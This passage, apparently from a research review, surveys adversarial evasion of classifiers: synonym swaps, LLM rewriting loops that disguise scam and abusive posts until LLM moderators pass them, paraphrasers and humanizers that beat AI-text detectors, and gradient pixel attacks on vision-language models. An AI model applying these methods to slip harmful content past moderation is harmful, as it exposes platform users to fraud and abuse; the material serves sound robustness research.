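In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues had crowd workers rate single swaps from four attacks, shown in context. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps scored above 5 out of 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree" that the meaning is preserved. At that rate, an attack that changes three words would make three acceptable swaps only 1.4% of the time (0.24 cubed). Averaging over the number of words each attack changes, they estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks did not preserve the meaning. This estimate treats swaps as independent and rejects a text for a single bad swap, which is a severe standard for a long review.

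Hauser and colleagues also found that TextFooler's sentence check compares each new version with the previous version instead of the original, so many small changes can add up to a large one without failing the check. When they compared every version with the original, at the same threshold, TextFooler's success rate against BERT dropped from 85% to 25% on news topics and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews. These reduced rates are still well above those Morris and colleagues found. Hauser and colleagues point out that the thresholds Morris and colleagues used also exclude some swaps that people accept.

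TextFooler's swaps may work because the replacements are rare in the classifier's training data, which makes them weak clues for it even if every reader knows them. In the news data, the words that TextFooler removed appeared a median of 736 times in BERT's training examples for the task, and their replacements appeared a median of 18 times.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked the attacks' word swaps against WordNet, a database that lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. The first attack they checked takes its replacements straight from WordNet. Of the 26,600 words it replaced, only 20.2% received a synonym for the right sense. About 75% received one for a different sense, as when "I highly recommend it" becomes "I highly urge it".

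The other sources of candidates did worse. Among the 30 nearest words in TextFooler's table, an average of 0.22 were synonyms for the right sense and about one was a synonym for another sense. BERT's suggestions contained even fewer. WordNet is a strict standard because it omits many acceptable replacements, and Chiang and Lee did not have people rate the unlisted words.

The automatic checks missed many changes in meaning and grammar. Replacing words with their opposites lowered the sentence encoder's similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. The grammar checker that Morris and colleagues used found an average of 0.97 errors in sentences where Chiang and Lee had deliberately broken an average of 4.37 verbs. Attacks held to stricter checks therefore tended to make swaps like "film" and "films", and some of their remaining success comes from bad grammar that the checker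 missed.

In the largest test with human readers, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (*How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, 2023) had 378 people read reviews altered by one of nine attacks. All the altered reviews had fooled a small relative of BERT. The readers decided whether each review was positive or negative, and whether a computer had altered it.

| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning preserved, 1–4 |
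|---|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |

BAE was the least suspicious of the three attacks but the worst at preserving the message. Readers agreed with the original label barely more often than chance, as one would expect from a method that looks for words that fit the surrounding text.

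TextFooler's 85.9% can be consistent with the findings of Hauser and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. A film review can lose much of its detail and still be clearly positive. Preserving tone would be enough for someone who only wants to get hateful or glowing text past a filter. A loan offer has to keep its terms and a false news story has to keep its claim, so the stricter test is more appropriate for them. The high suspicion rates matter much more to phishers than to spammers.

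### Large language models, and whether size helps

Early results gave some support to the idea that larger models trained on far more text would resist these swaps better, since they should have processed "stirring" and "splendid" often enough to treat them as praise. On IMDB reviews, TextFooler succeeded 99.7% of the time against a small network without BERT's broad training, compared with 85% against BERT. But in Li, Ma and colleagues' tests, a version of BERT with about three times as many weights did no better than the standard one. BERT-Attack succeeded on 87% of the IMDB reviews that each had labelled correctly.

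*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), a large study of classification tasks, described earlier evidence on model size as uncertain. It cited, among other results, a weak link between size and resistance to attack that was based on only three model sizes.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), a more recent comparison, found that larger models were not consistently harder to attack. It tested reward models, which score how good a chatbot's answer is, much as a classifier scores how bad a message is. The three versions had 1, 3 and 8 billion weights and no known adversarial training. The 3-billion-weight version was generally the hardest to attack, but attacks that inserted whole sentences succeeded more often as model size increased. Not all of the attacks were synonym swaps, so the results are only indirect evidence about that method,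 but they give no reason to rely on model size alone.

Few studies have directly measured the effect of word swaps on the large models that platforms now use. Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024), in *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, attacked five language models on sentiment classification and found that word and character changes had very different effects, so a model's resistance to one poorly predicts its resistance to the other. *SEP-Attack* (2026), which uses surrogate models to prepare its altered texts, still targeted BERT and two older kinds of network. It also reported higher success rates than earlier methods against Mistral and GPT-3.5, but neither is close to the leading models of 2026.

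Word swaps have also done poorly against multi-stage fact-checking systems. The high success rates from 2019 and 2020 are therefore weak evidence of how well word swaps work against today's moderation systems. The largest model in the 2026 size comparison is also still much smaller than the leading models.

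## Rewriting whole passages with language models

Swapping words leaves most of a text unchanged, including the order of ideas, the length and the tone, while a paraphrase keeps only the meaning. The five-word filter gives 3.5 points to "You are a winner! Reply to claim your free prize." A sender could instead write, "Your number came up in our draw. There is nothing to pay, so just write back and we will send it." This makes the same offer but scores zero because it contains none of the filter's five words. A table of synonyms could not have produced the second version, since few of its words correspond to particular words in the first.

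Current classifiers process the whole passage, so they often recognise an offer in unfamiliar wording. But because they learn from examples, their scores also depend partly on features that are common in such messages, such as stock phrases and exclamation marks. The more a classifier relies on these features, the more a paraphrase lowers its score.

Paraphrasing by hand takes time, which used to limit how many versions a spammer could try. A language model writes a new version in seconds and can produce more if the first ones fail.

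### The feedback loop

Researchers now automate the whole process as a loop with four steps:

1. A language model rewrites the text, following written instructions.
2. A program checks whether the rewrite keeps the original meaning.
3. The program submits the rewrite to the classifier and records the verdict.
4. If the rewrite fails, a language model reviews what went wrong and changes the instructions for the next round.

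The loop can work with only the classifier's label, whereas TextFooler needs scores to rank the words. The loop also doesn't have to start over with each text, as TextFooler does, because instructions that work on one scam message may work on many others.

The meaning check is necessary because language models change more than the user asks for. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had language models revise essays that people wrote in 2021. The meaning shifted significantly even when the request was only for grammar edits. Rewriting a text to get it past a classifier encourages much bigger changes, and the easiest way to pass is to remove whatever the classifier was trained to detect.

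### EvoHarmBench

Jian and colleagues ran this kind of loop against content moderators in EvoHarmBench, the source of the 80.3% figure in the first section. They started with 5,002 real posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. Every post had passed moderation before users reported it, so its writer had already disguised it once. The posts cover gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, spam, and advertising that steers people to outside contacts. Five professional moderators noted what each post really meant and how its writer had hidden that meaning.

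The team sorted the posts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts with similar messages and disguises. The loop develops one set of instructions for each cluster, which is closer to what a spammer needs than one lucky rewrite because the same instructions work for many similar posts.

In each round, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rewrote the posts in a cluster, and the moderator under test returned a verdict and a short reason. DeepSeek then compared each rewrite with the original and scored how recognisable the harmful message still was. The cluster's score was the average of these scores, counting blocked posts as zero. Finally, DeepSeek judged whether the rewrites were too blunt or too obscure and proposed new instructions, which the loop kept only if they raised the cluster's score.

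Suppose a cluster has four posts. The moderator blocks one, and the other three pass with meaning scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The cluster's score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0) / 4, or 0.475. The published success rate counts only posts that pass with a meaning score of at least 0.5, so here it would be two out of four, or 50%.

The 13 moderators were seven large commercial models and six small ones. The table gives the results for the large models after 12 rounds.

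| Moderator | Posts missed without rewriting | Rewrites that passed with their meaning intact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

Both columns are percentages of all 5,002 posts. The moderators caught 61.6% of the posts at first, and rewriting raised the attack success rate by 42 percentage points, so the success rate on posts that a moderator first caught must average at least 68%. The 38.4% that the moderators missed before rewriting is not a normal miss rate, because the team chose posts that had already evaded a real platform. The moderators' instructions may have raised it further. For example, the rules for advertising posts required the model to let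 a post through when the evidence was thin. But the same rules applied before and after rewriting, so they can't explain the increase.

Most of the gains came in the first few rounds. Pornography (91.7%) and gambling and fraud (89.8%) were the easiest categories to disguise, and abuse was the hardest (62.5%), perhaps because a rewritten insult still has to be insulting to be worth posting. The success rate was above 80% in 139 of the 229 clusters. In one cluster promoting gambling platforms, the large models caught every post before rewriting, but 85.7% passed afterward.

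The small models did worse, and attacks on them succeeded 91.2% of the time on average. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three of them on 5,000 posts from a real moderation platform, half harmful and half harmless. The success rate against Qwen3-4B fell from 92.2% to 89.1%, but rose slightly against Qwen3-8B (91.2% to 91.4%) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (90.6% to 92.5%). The posts were a fixed set with no output from the loop, so this was not adversarial training. The results show that training on more examples of ordinary moderation is not enough to stop the attack.

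The results depend heavily on the model that does the rewriting. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the loop succeeded 73.0% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5, which mostly refused, added warnings or wrote versions that broke no rules. Gemini missed 37.1% of the posts without any rewriting, so a spammer would gain almost nothing from Qwen3-32B and would do better to send the original post than to use GPT-5.5. The comparison doesn't quite isolate rewriting ability, because the team also changed the model that judged meaning each time it changed the rewriter.

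That judge agrees only partly with people. In a sample of 438 rewrites that had passed a moderator, the judge accepted 272, and people agreed that 228 of these (83.8%) still carried the harmful message. It rejected the other 166, but people could still understand 128 of them. The judge matched the human verdict 60.7% of the time, while a judge that accepted everything would have matched it 81.3%.

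Jian and colleagues conclude that their success rate is a lower bound, but their numbers don't establish this. If the sample is representative, people would confirm about 67 of the 80 successes in every 100 rewrites. The moderator blocked some of the other 20, and the judge rejected the rest after they passed. Even if all 20 had passed the moderator, people would have understood only about 15. The true rate is therefore between about 67% and 82%, still far above 38.4%.

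The benchmark contains no harmless posts, so it doesn't measure false positives. All the posts are in Chinese, which offers disguises that English lacks, such as splitting a character into its parts. The loop could use such tricks alongside paraphrase, so the results don't isolate the effect of rewording. The loop also received the moderator's reasons, which users don't get when their posts just disappear. Still, many of the rewrites worked on moderators that the loop had never queried, as the section on transfer describes.

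### Systems that look up evidence

Automated fact-checkers are harder to evade by rewording than classifiers that judge wording alone, because they search for evidence and compare the claim with it. An attacker can rewrite the claim but usually can't change the evidence, so a rewrite has to make either the search or the comparison fail.

In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems on 500 political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, most of them false. The attacker saw only "true" or "false" (hard-label access) and could make at most 10 queries per claim. One copy of GPT-4o rewrote the claim, and another revised the instructions after each failure. Every rewrite had to score as similar to the original on two measures, keep the same core assertion as judged by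 GPT-4o, and pass a check for readable English.

| System | How it finds evidence | Accuracy on unaltered claims | Best word or character attack | Paraphrase, fixed instructions | Paraphrase, revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Live web search | 86.2% | 1.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| ICL | Google search | 71.2% | 3.9% | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Verifact | Google search | 82.4% | 2.2% | 35.9% | 40.3% |
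| ClaimBuster | Word matching | 61.0% | 26.6% | 95.0% | 97.0% |

The last three columns are attack success rates on claims that the system first judged correctly. (One word-level attack scored 0% against Perplexity, which had misjudged 13.8% of the claims before any change, so the rates can't include those.)

Paraphrasing did much better than word swaps, but the gap reflects better access to the target as well as better rewriting. TextFooler and the other older attacks need scores, which these systems don't provide, so Bethany and colleagues ran them against a surrogate model. The paraphrasing agents queried the real target up to 10 times. The team argues that the version with fixed instructions shows how much of the gap comes from rewriting alone, but that version also queried the target directly.

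Revising the instructions helped most where evasion was harder. It added 10 points against ICL and 5 against Perplexity, but only 2 against ClaimBuster, where almost any rewrite worked. With full records of earlier attempts, the loop reached 60% to 75% of its final success rate within four rounds.

ClaimBuster, the oldest system, searches for evidence by matching words. When a claim used different words, it often returned a result of not enough information, which Bethany and colleagues counted as an error. The 97% therefore mostly measures how often the search found nothing. That may be enough for someone spreading a false claim, since no warning appears. A live web search handles new wording better because it can find evidence that expresses the same idea in different words.

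Bethany and colleagues link a system's resistance to evasion with three features: its search method, how closely its search and judgement work together, and its accuracy on unaltered claims. The evidence for each link is thin because it comes from only four systems, which differ in many ways. The link with accuracy is especially weak, because Verifact was more accurate than ICL but easier to evade.

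The successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and much harder to read. They also contained more hedging words, such as "reportedly", "might" and "potentially", so some may have changed the original meaning despite passing the meaning check. "The senator reportedly took the money" is a weaker claim than "The senator took the money", and a fact-checker may be right to treat the two differently. The team set its similarity thresholds using human ratings of 200 other pairs, but no person reviewed the successful rewrites.

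To counter the difficult prose, Bethany and colleagues had GPT-4o restate each claim in plain language, without unnecessary qualifiers, before the fact-checker processed it. The attack success rate fell from 30.4% to 10.6% against ICL. It roughly halved against Verifact (to 20.8%) and Perplexity (to 10.4%), and fell to 58.3% against ClaimBuster, where simplifying the claim could not fix the search. They appear to have tested the defence on rewrites made for the undefended systems, so an adaptive attack might find rewrites that survive simplification. They also give no figure for how the extra step affects accuracy on ordinary claims.

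### Detectors of AI-written text

Schools, publishers and platforms use classifiers to tell whether a person or a language model wrote a text, even though the content itself may be harmless. Someone passing off an AI-written essay as their own only needs the rewrite to make roughly the same points and sound natural, so they can reword it in many ways.

Many detectors run the text through a language model and measure how predictable its words are. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their writing is usually more predictable than a person's. DetectGPT, for example, changes a few words and measures how far the text's probability falls, because it tends to fall further for AI text. Binoculars compares the measurements of two related models. Other detectors are trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Both kinds of detector depend on the choice and order of words, which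 a paraphrase changes.

A false positive from an AI-text detector can mean accusing an honest student of cheating, so researchers usually set the detector's threshold to flag only 1% of human texts and measure how much AI text it still catches. The detection rates below use this 1% false positive rate unless stated otherwise.

In the best-known early work, *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues built a paraphrasing model called DIPPER. They trained it on different English translations of the same foreign novels, which are natural examples of paraphrase because they express the same content in different words. DIPPER has one control for how many words to change and another for how much to reorder the text.

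One pass through DIPPER with both controls set high cut DetectGPT's detection rate on text from GPT-2, a 2019 model, from 70.3% to 4.6%. The rate for GPTZero, a commercial detector, fell from 13.9% to 1.2%, and the rate for OpenAI's own classifier fell from 21.6% to 14.8%, but both were already low. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. These results are now out of date, since both the detectors and the models that write the text have changed.

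Krishna and colleagues also proposed that the company behind a language model store everything the model writes, then check whether a suspect text closely resembles a stored passage, rather than judging its style. With 15 million stored passages, this caught 97.3% of paraphrased passages in the style of old books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia. The method works poorly on texts shorter than about 50 tokens, raises privacy concerns, and can't cover models that people run on their own computers.

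Running DIPPER once no longer has as large an effect as it once did. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors on text from 2024 or earlier. The detection rate of Binoculars fell from 74% to 68%, and that of Fast-DetectGPT, a successor to DetectGPT, from 69% to 59%. All nine detectors caught less, and some of the weaker ones lost far more than these two, including one that fell from 41% to 18%. Shill and Nandi attribute the smaller effect to traces that the paraphraser, itself a language model, leaves in the text.

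Detectors may well also flag honest writers who use a paraphrasing tool to improve their English. When Shill and Nandi ran human texts through the paraphrasing model DIPPER, Binoculars flagged 14% of them and Fast-DetectGPT 20%, although both thresholds were set to flag only 1% of unaltered human writing.

Synonym swaps lowered detection more than paraphrasing did. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%. Binoculars is especially vulnerable because it measures how predictable text is. AI text consists largely of likely words, and a synonym is usually less likely than the word it replaces. Detection rates fell much less for two detectors trained on examples, from 24% to 16% and from 23% to 17%, but these had caught little to begin with.

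### Rewriters trained against detectors

A paraphraser trained against detectors is far more effective. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, by rewarding it for rewrites that two detectors scored as human. They also rewarded similarity to the original, with one tenth of the weight. They tested the model on 14,656 AI texts, with one rewrite for each and no further queries.

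| Detector | Unaltered AI text caught | After a plain paraphrase | After the trained paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (used in training) | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (used in training) | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% |
| MAGE | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% |
| Average | 45.0% | 28.4% | 2.4% |

Before any rewriting, Binoculars performs much worse in Ranganath and Ramesh's test than in Shill and Nandi's, probably because Ranganath and Ramesh ran it with smaller language models. They report attack success rates of 97.6% for the trained paraphraser and 71.6% for a plain paraphrase, but these figures include the 55% of AI texts that the detectors missed before rewriting. On texts that the detectors first caught, the average rates are about 95% and at least 37%, respectively.

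The trained paraphraser preserved meaning much less well than plain paraphrasing did. An automatic test of whether the original and the rewrite imply each other gave the plain paraphrases 0.97 out of 1 and the trained paraphraser's output 0.32. A language model that rated similarity from 1 to 5 gave them 4.06 and 2.64, respectively. The sentence-similarity score used in the reward differed much less (0.97 against 0.90), and the same insensitivity to changes in meaning let TextFooler's swaps through. A student would have to correct many of these rewrites before safely handing them in.

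*Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier trained paraphrasers. It proposes improving the model's evasion only among rewrites that stay close enough to the original in meaning.

Guidance from the detector can also make the edits smaller. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), rewriting guided by the features that a detector responds to changed 6% to 29% of the words in one pass, compared with 24% to 39% for ordinary paraphrasing prompts. Of the AI texts that the detector had first flagged, two to ten times as many escaped detection after guided rewriting as after ordinary paraphrasing, with false positives held fixed.

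### Commercial detectors and humanizers

The detectors in these experiments are mostly free research tools, and the leading commercial ones do better on unaltered text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram was the only tool they tested that could keep false positives at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero correctly labelled every text in a sample of 200 human and 200 AI texts. With only 200 human texts, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

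In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors against a commercial humanizer, a tool that rewrites AI text so that detectors will take it for human writing. They had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite or replace the abstracts of 642 academic papers, then ran the results through the humanizer. Both detectors failed on the humanized text at a fixed score threshold of 0.5, at which neither flagged any of the 306 original abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

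Pangram missed 19.4% of the AI versions of those older abstracts before the humanizer rewrote them and 98.5% afterwards. GPTZero's miss rate rose from 44.2% to 96.0%. The results for recent papers were similar. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts were still accurate, so the share that a researcher could use is unknown. The average length of the abstracts grew from 180 words to 229.

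Pangram's developers had reported better results earlier in *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025). They studied 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools and found that many detectors failed on the tools' output. They also trained a detector on humanized text and reported that it still worked against a rewriting model they had optimised to beat it. The newer result with Pangram 3.2 shows that at least the version on sale does not resist every humanizer.

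Pangram attributes its misses to a tradeoff with false positives. It says that some of its internal models detect humanized text almost perfectly, but that it doesn't release them because they flag more human writing. Nobody outside the company can check this claim, although it is consistent with how classifiers behave in general, since lowering the threshold catches more targets but also produces more false positives.

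Karr and colleagues also tested the detectors on existing abstracts that Gemini had only polished. Pangram flagged 64% of those from the older papers and 80% of those from the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The researchers asked Gemini for better and more natural prose, which goes beyond correcting grammar, and institutions differ on whether they allow that. Still, both detectors were far more likely to flag an abstract that a person wrote and a model polished than one that a model wrote entirely and the humanizer then reworded.

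## Pixel changes calculated from a model's gradients

Programs that attack text have to search for replacements, because there is no word halfway between "free" and "complimentary" to try next. Images can be adjusted in smaller steps. A digital image stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, usually from 0 to 255, and people don't notice when one of them changes from 120 to 121. An attacker with white-box access can use the model's gradients to calculate whether to raise or lower each number to make the classifier err.

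### Which way each pixel should move

A simple image classifier can work like the five-word filter, with one weight for each number in the image. To lower the score for "not allowed", the attacker decreases the numbers with positive weights and increases those with negative weights.

In a neural network, the effect of one pixel on the score depends on the other pixels. But for any given image, a program can calculate how fast the score would change if one pixel value rose slightly and the rest stayed the same. The gradient is the full list of these rates. Developers train a network by using gradients to adjust its weights while the images stay fixed. An attacker uses the same software to adjust the image while the weights stay fixed.

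Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a formula that does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

- x is the original image, written as a list of numbers scaled to run from 0 to 1, and x′ is the altered image.
- y is the correct label, and θ stands for the network's weights.
- L is the loss, a number that rises as the classifier's score for the correct label falls.
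- ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss, with one rate for each number in x.
- "sign" keeps only the direction of each rate, +1 or −1.
- ε (epsilon) is the budget, the most that any number in the image may change.

The formula uses only the sign of each rate, not its size, because the budget limits the change to each number separately. The attacker therefore gains by changing every number by the full amount, even in pixels that barely matter. If a moderation classifier has only two labels, raising the loss on a prohibited image pushes the classifier towards "allowed". With many labels, an attacker who wants a particular one puts it in place of y and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

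### Why invisible changes are enough

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the worst possible perturbation shifts a linear score by ε × m × n, where ε is the budget, m is the average size of the weights and n is how many numbers the image contains. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 numbers. If the average weight size is only 0.001 and the budget is 4/255, or four brightness levels out of 255, the shift is 0.0157 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 2.4. That would more than cancel the word "free" in the five-word filter.

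Suppose instead that a coin flip decides whether each number goes up or down by 4/255. Most of the shifts cancel out, and the typical total grows only with the square root of n, which is 388 here. The score moves by about 0.0157 × 0.001 × 388, or 0.006. The calculated change moves the score 388 times as far, though it is no bigger at any pixel. This is why a classifier can handle a grainy photograph well but fail on one with no visible noise.

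The worst shift is smaller for smaller images. A thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so with the same weights and budget its worst shift is about 0.05.

Experiments on real classifiers fit the arithmetic. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong after the one-step change. A small neural network misread 89.4% of altered digits, and still misread between 86% and 90% after training on digits with random noise of the same size. Each pixel in the digits could change by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which is easy to notice but leaves the digits readable. Photographs needed much smaller changes. GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, changed its label for one photograph after a change no larger than the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store.

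### Repeating the step

In a neural network the gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that was right at the start may be wrong halfway. The usual remedy is to take small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. Researchers call this projected gradient descent, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

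xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))]

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, α (alpha) is the size of one step, and Π is the projection, which moves any value more than ε from its original back to the limit. If ε is four levels and α is two, a value of 120 might go to 122, then 124, then 126, which the projection moves back to 124. If the gradient then changes sign, the value returns to 122.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether the result depends on the starting point by running the procedure from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The loss levelled off after a few steps and reached very similar final values across runs. The altered images were far apart, so an attacker can succeed with many different perturbations of the same image. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, although they couldn't rule out isolated perturbations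 that raise the loss far more.

White-box attacks still succeed nearly every time against undefended image classifiers. *Trans-defense* (2025) used a multi-step attack to cut the accuracy of two standard networks on CIFAR-10, a test set of small photographs in ten categories, from 92.1% and 90.1% to 1.3% and 0.5%. The attack therefore succeeded on about 99% of the images that each network had first labelled correctly. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports success rates of 94.9% to 99.3% against the ResNet-50 network, even though the attacks it tested are designed mainly to work on other models. In *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026), the accuracy of a classifier trained on a condensed version of CIFAR-10 fell from 69.8% to 0.86% under a single-step attack and to 0.06% under a multi-step one. Adversarially trained classifiers resist these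 attacks much better.

### Making one picture register as another

A moderator might ask a vision-language model "Does this advertise drugs?" one week and word the question differently the next, so a perturbation calculated for one question may fail on another. The attacker can avoid this problem by targeting the vision encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, called a representation, that the language model works from. If the representation of a prohibited picture resembles that of a harmless one, the wording of the question matters much less.

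Sabour and colleagues proposed this approach for ordinary image classifiers. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) writes it as finding the image I that makes

‖φₖ(I) − φₖ(I_g)‖² as small as possible, subject to ‖I − I_s‖∞ < δ

I_s is the source image that the attacker wants to get through, and I_g is a guide image, such as a landscape. φₖ(I) is the network's output at layer k for input I, so the first expression is the squared distance between two representations. The second keeps the change to every number in the image below δ. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that the attacker needs to choose a guide image and a layer but doesn't need a target label.

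Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, applied the idea to Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model from Alibaba. The model divides a picture into a grid and passes a representation of each square to its language model. The attack pushes each square's representation towards that of the same square in the guide image. They tested 469 pairs of photographs, asking the model in separate questions what the main object was, whether the guide's object was there, and whether the original object was there.

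| Largest change to any pixel value | Model confirms the guide's object | Model also names it and denies the original |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% |

The stricter rate reached 72% at 16/255. A comparison attack, which calculated changes to make the model give a chosen answer to one question, leveled off at about 24% even when larger changes were allowed, largely because the model still reported the original object when asked about it. On video, where the attacker can alter every frame that the model samples, matching representations fully replaced the content in 35.9% of clips at 1/255, a limit that lets each pixel value change by at most one level.

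The model often blended the two pictures into one scene, even when the replacement counted as complete. In one such case, it described the guide image's tabby cat lying on the sunlit steps from the original photograph of a dog. A blend that keeps the original object may not help an evader, since a moderator that reports both the harmful object and the harmless one can still block the picture. But the evader doesn't need the guide's object to appear, so the strict rate uses a higher standard than evasion requires.

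Zhang and colleagues fed the altered images directly into the model at the resolution they were prepared for, and did not require the changes to survive compression or resizing. They used a single language model to judge the answers and did not check its judgments against people's. The attack did not converge on LLaVA-1.5, an older model, within the 500 steps they allowed.

This kind of attack takes little compute because the encoder is small. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, calculated gradients through the encoder alone in four open models. They tried pushing the image's representation away from the original in any direction, and pulling it towards that of a randomly chosen photograph. The rates below are for a budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 brightness levels.

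| Model | Encoder's share of the weights | Description no longer matches the original | Description matches the chosen photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 93.0% | 2.0% |

The third column is closer to what an evader needs, but it somewhat overstates the risk because a description can stop matching the original and still mention something prohibited. The low rates in the last column may be due more to a weak attack than to a strong model. Zhang and colleagues' attack fully replaced the content in 33% of pictures on a model from the same Qwen2.5-VL family, with less than a third of the budget and a stricter test.

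The strength of the attack matters just as much when the goal is only to break the model. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked LLaVA with pixel changes of up to 8/255. One run of a repeated-step attack cut its accuracy on questions about pictures from 54.6% to 12.5%. A stronger version, which used several correct answers as labels and attacked the pictures LLaVA still got right again, cut it to zero. Attacks that aimed for a particular caption succeeded almost every time, though on only 25 pictures with three captions each. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) reports 100% white-box success against a version of CLIP, the model that supplies LLaVA's vision encoder, on the task of matching pictures with captions.

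### Why the weakness exists

Researchers have known about these perturbations for more than a decade and still disagree about the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the arithmetic for a linear score applies almost unchanged to neural networks, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make training easier. When they moved an image steadily in the direction given by their formula, the scores changed almost linearly and the wrong label held over a wide range of distances. In their tests, a network with strongly curved responses still mislabelled 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the more linear network.

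Linearity is not the whole reason these pixel changes work. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If linearity were the whole cause, an image and its altered version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the gradient-sign direction crosses more boundaries than a random direction does. A looser version of the explanation could still hold, since small shifts can add up across boundaries if the score keeps moving the same way. But this doesn't explain why training gives weight to patterns that people don't notice.

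Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that those patterns are useful. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to average zero. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, meaning that f(x) is higher on average for images labelled +1 than for those labelled −1. It is robust if the average of y · f(x) stays above zero even after an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each image. Useful features that are not robust still help classify ordinary photographs, so ordinary training does not discourage a model from using them.

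In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered every training image until a standard classifier gave it a new, randomly chosen label, then stored it under that label. A dog photograph, for example, might be altered until it was classified as a cat, then labelled "cat". To a person, the whole set looks mislabelled. The researchers trained a new classifier on only these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on a simplified version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Training on the original images gave 95.3% and 96.6%. In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and accuracy was still 43.7% and 64.4%.

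The perturbations must therefore have carried real information about cats. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged two limits to their findings. Gabriel Goh found that a small part of the accuracy in the random-label version could come from visible features leaking into the new labels. Preetum Nakkiran built perturbations that fool a classifier, but a new classifier learns nothing from them, so some of the vulnerability has another source. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputed that these patterns count as useful features at all.

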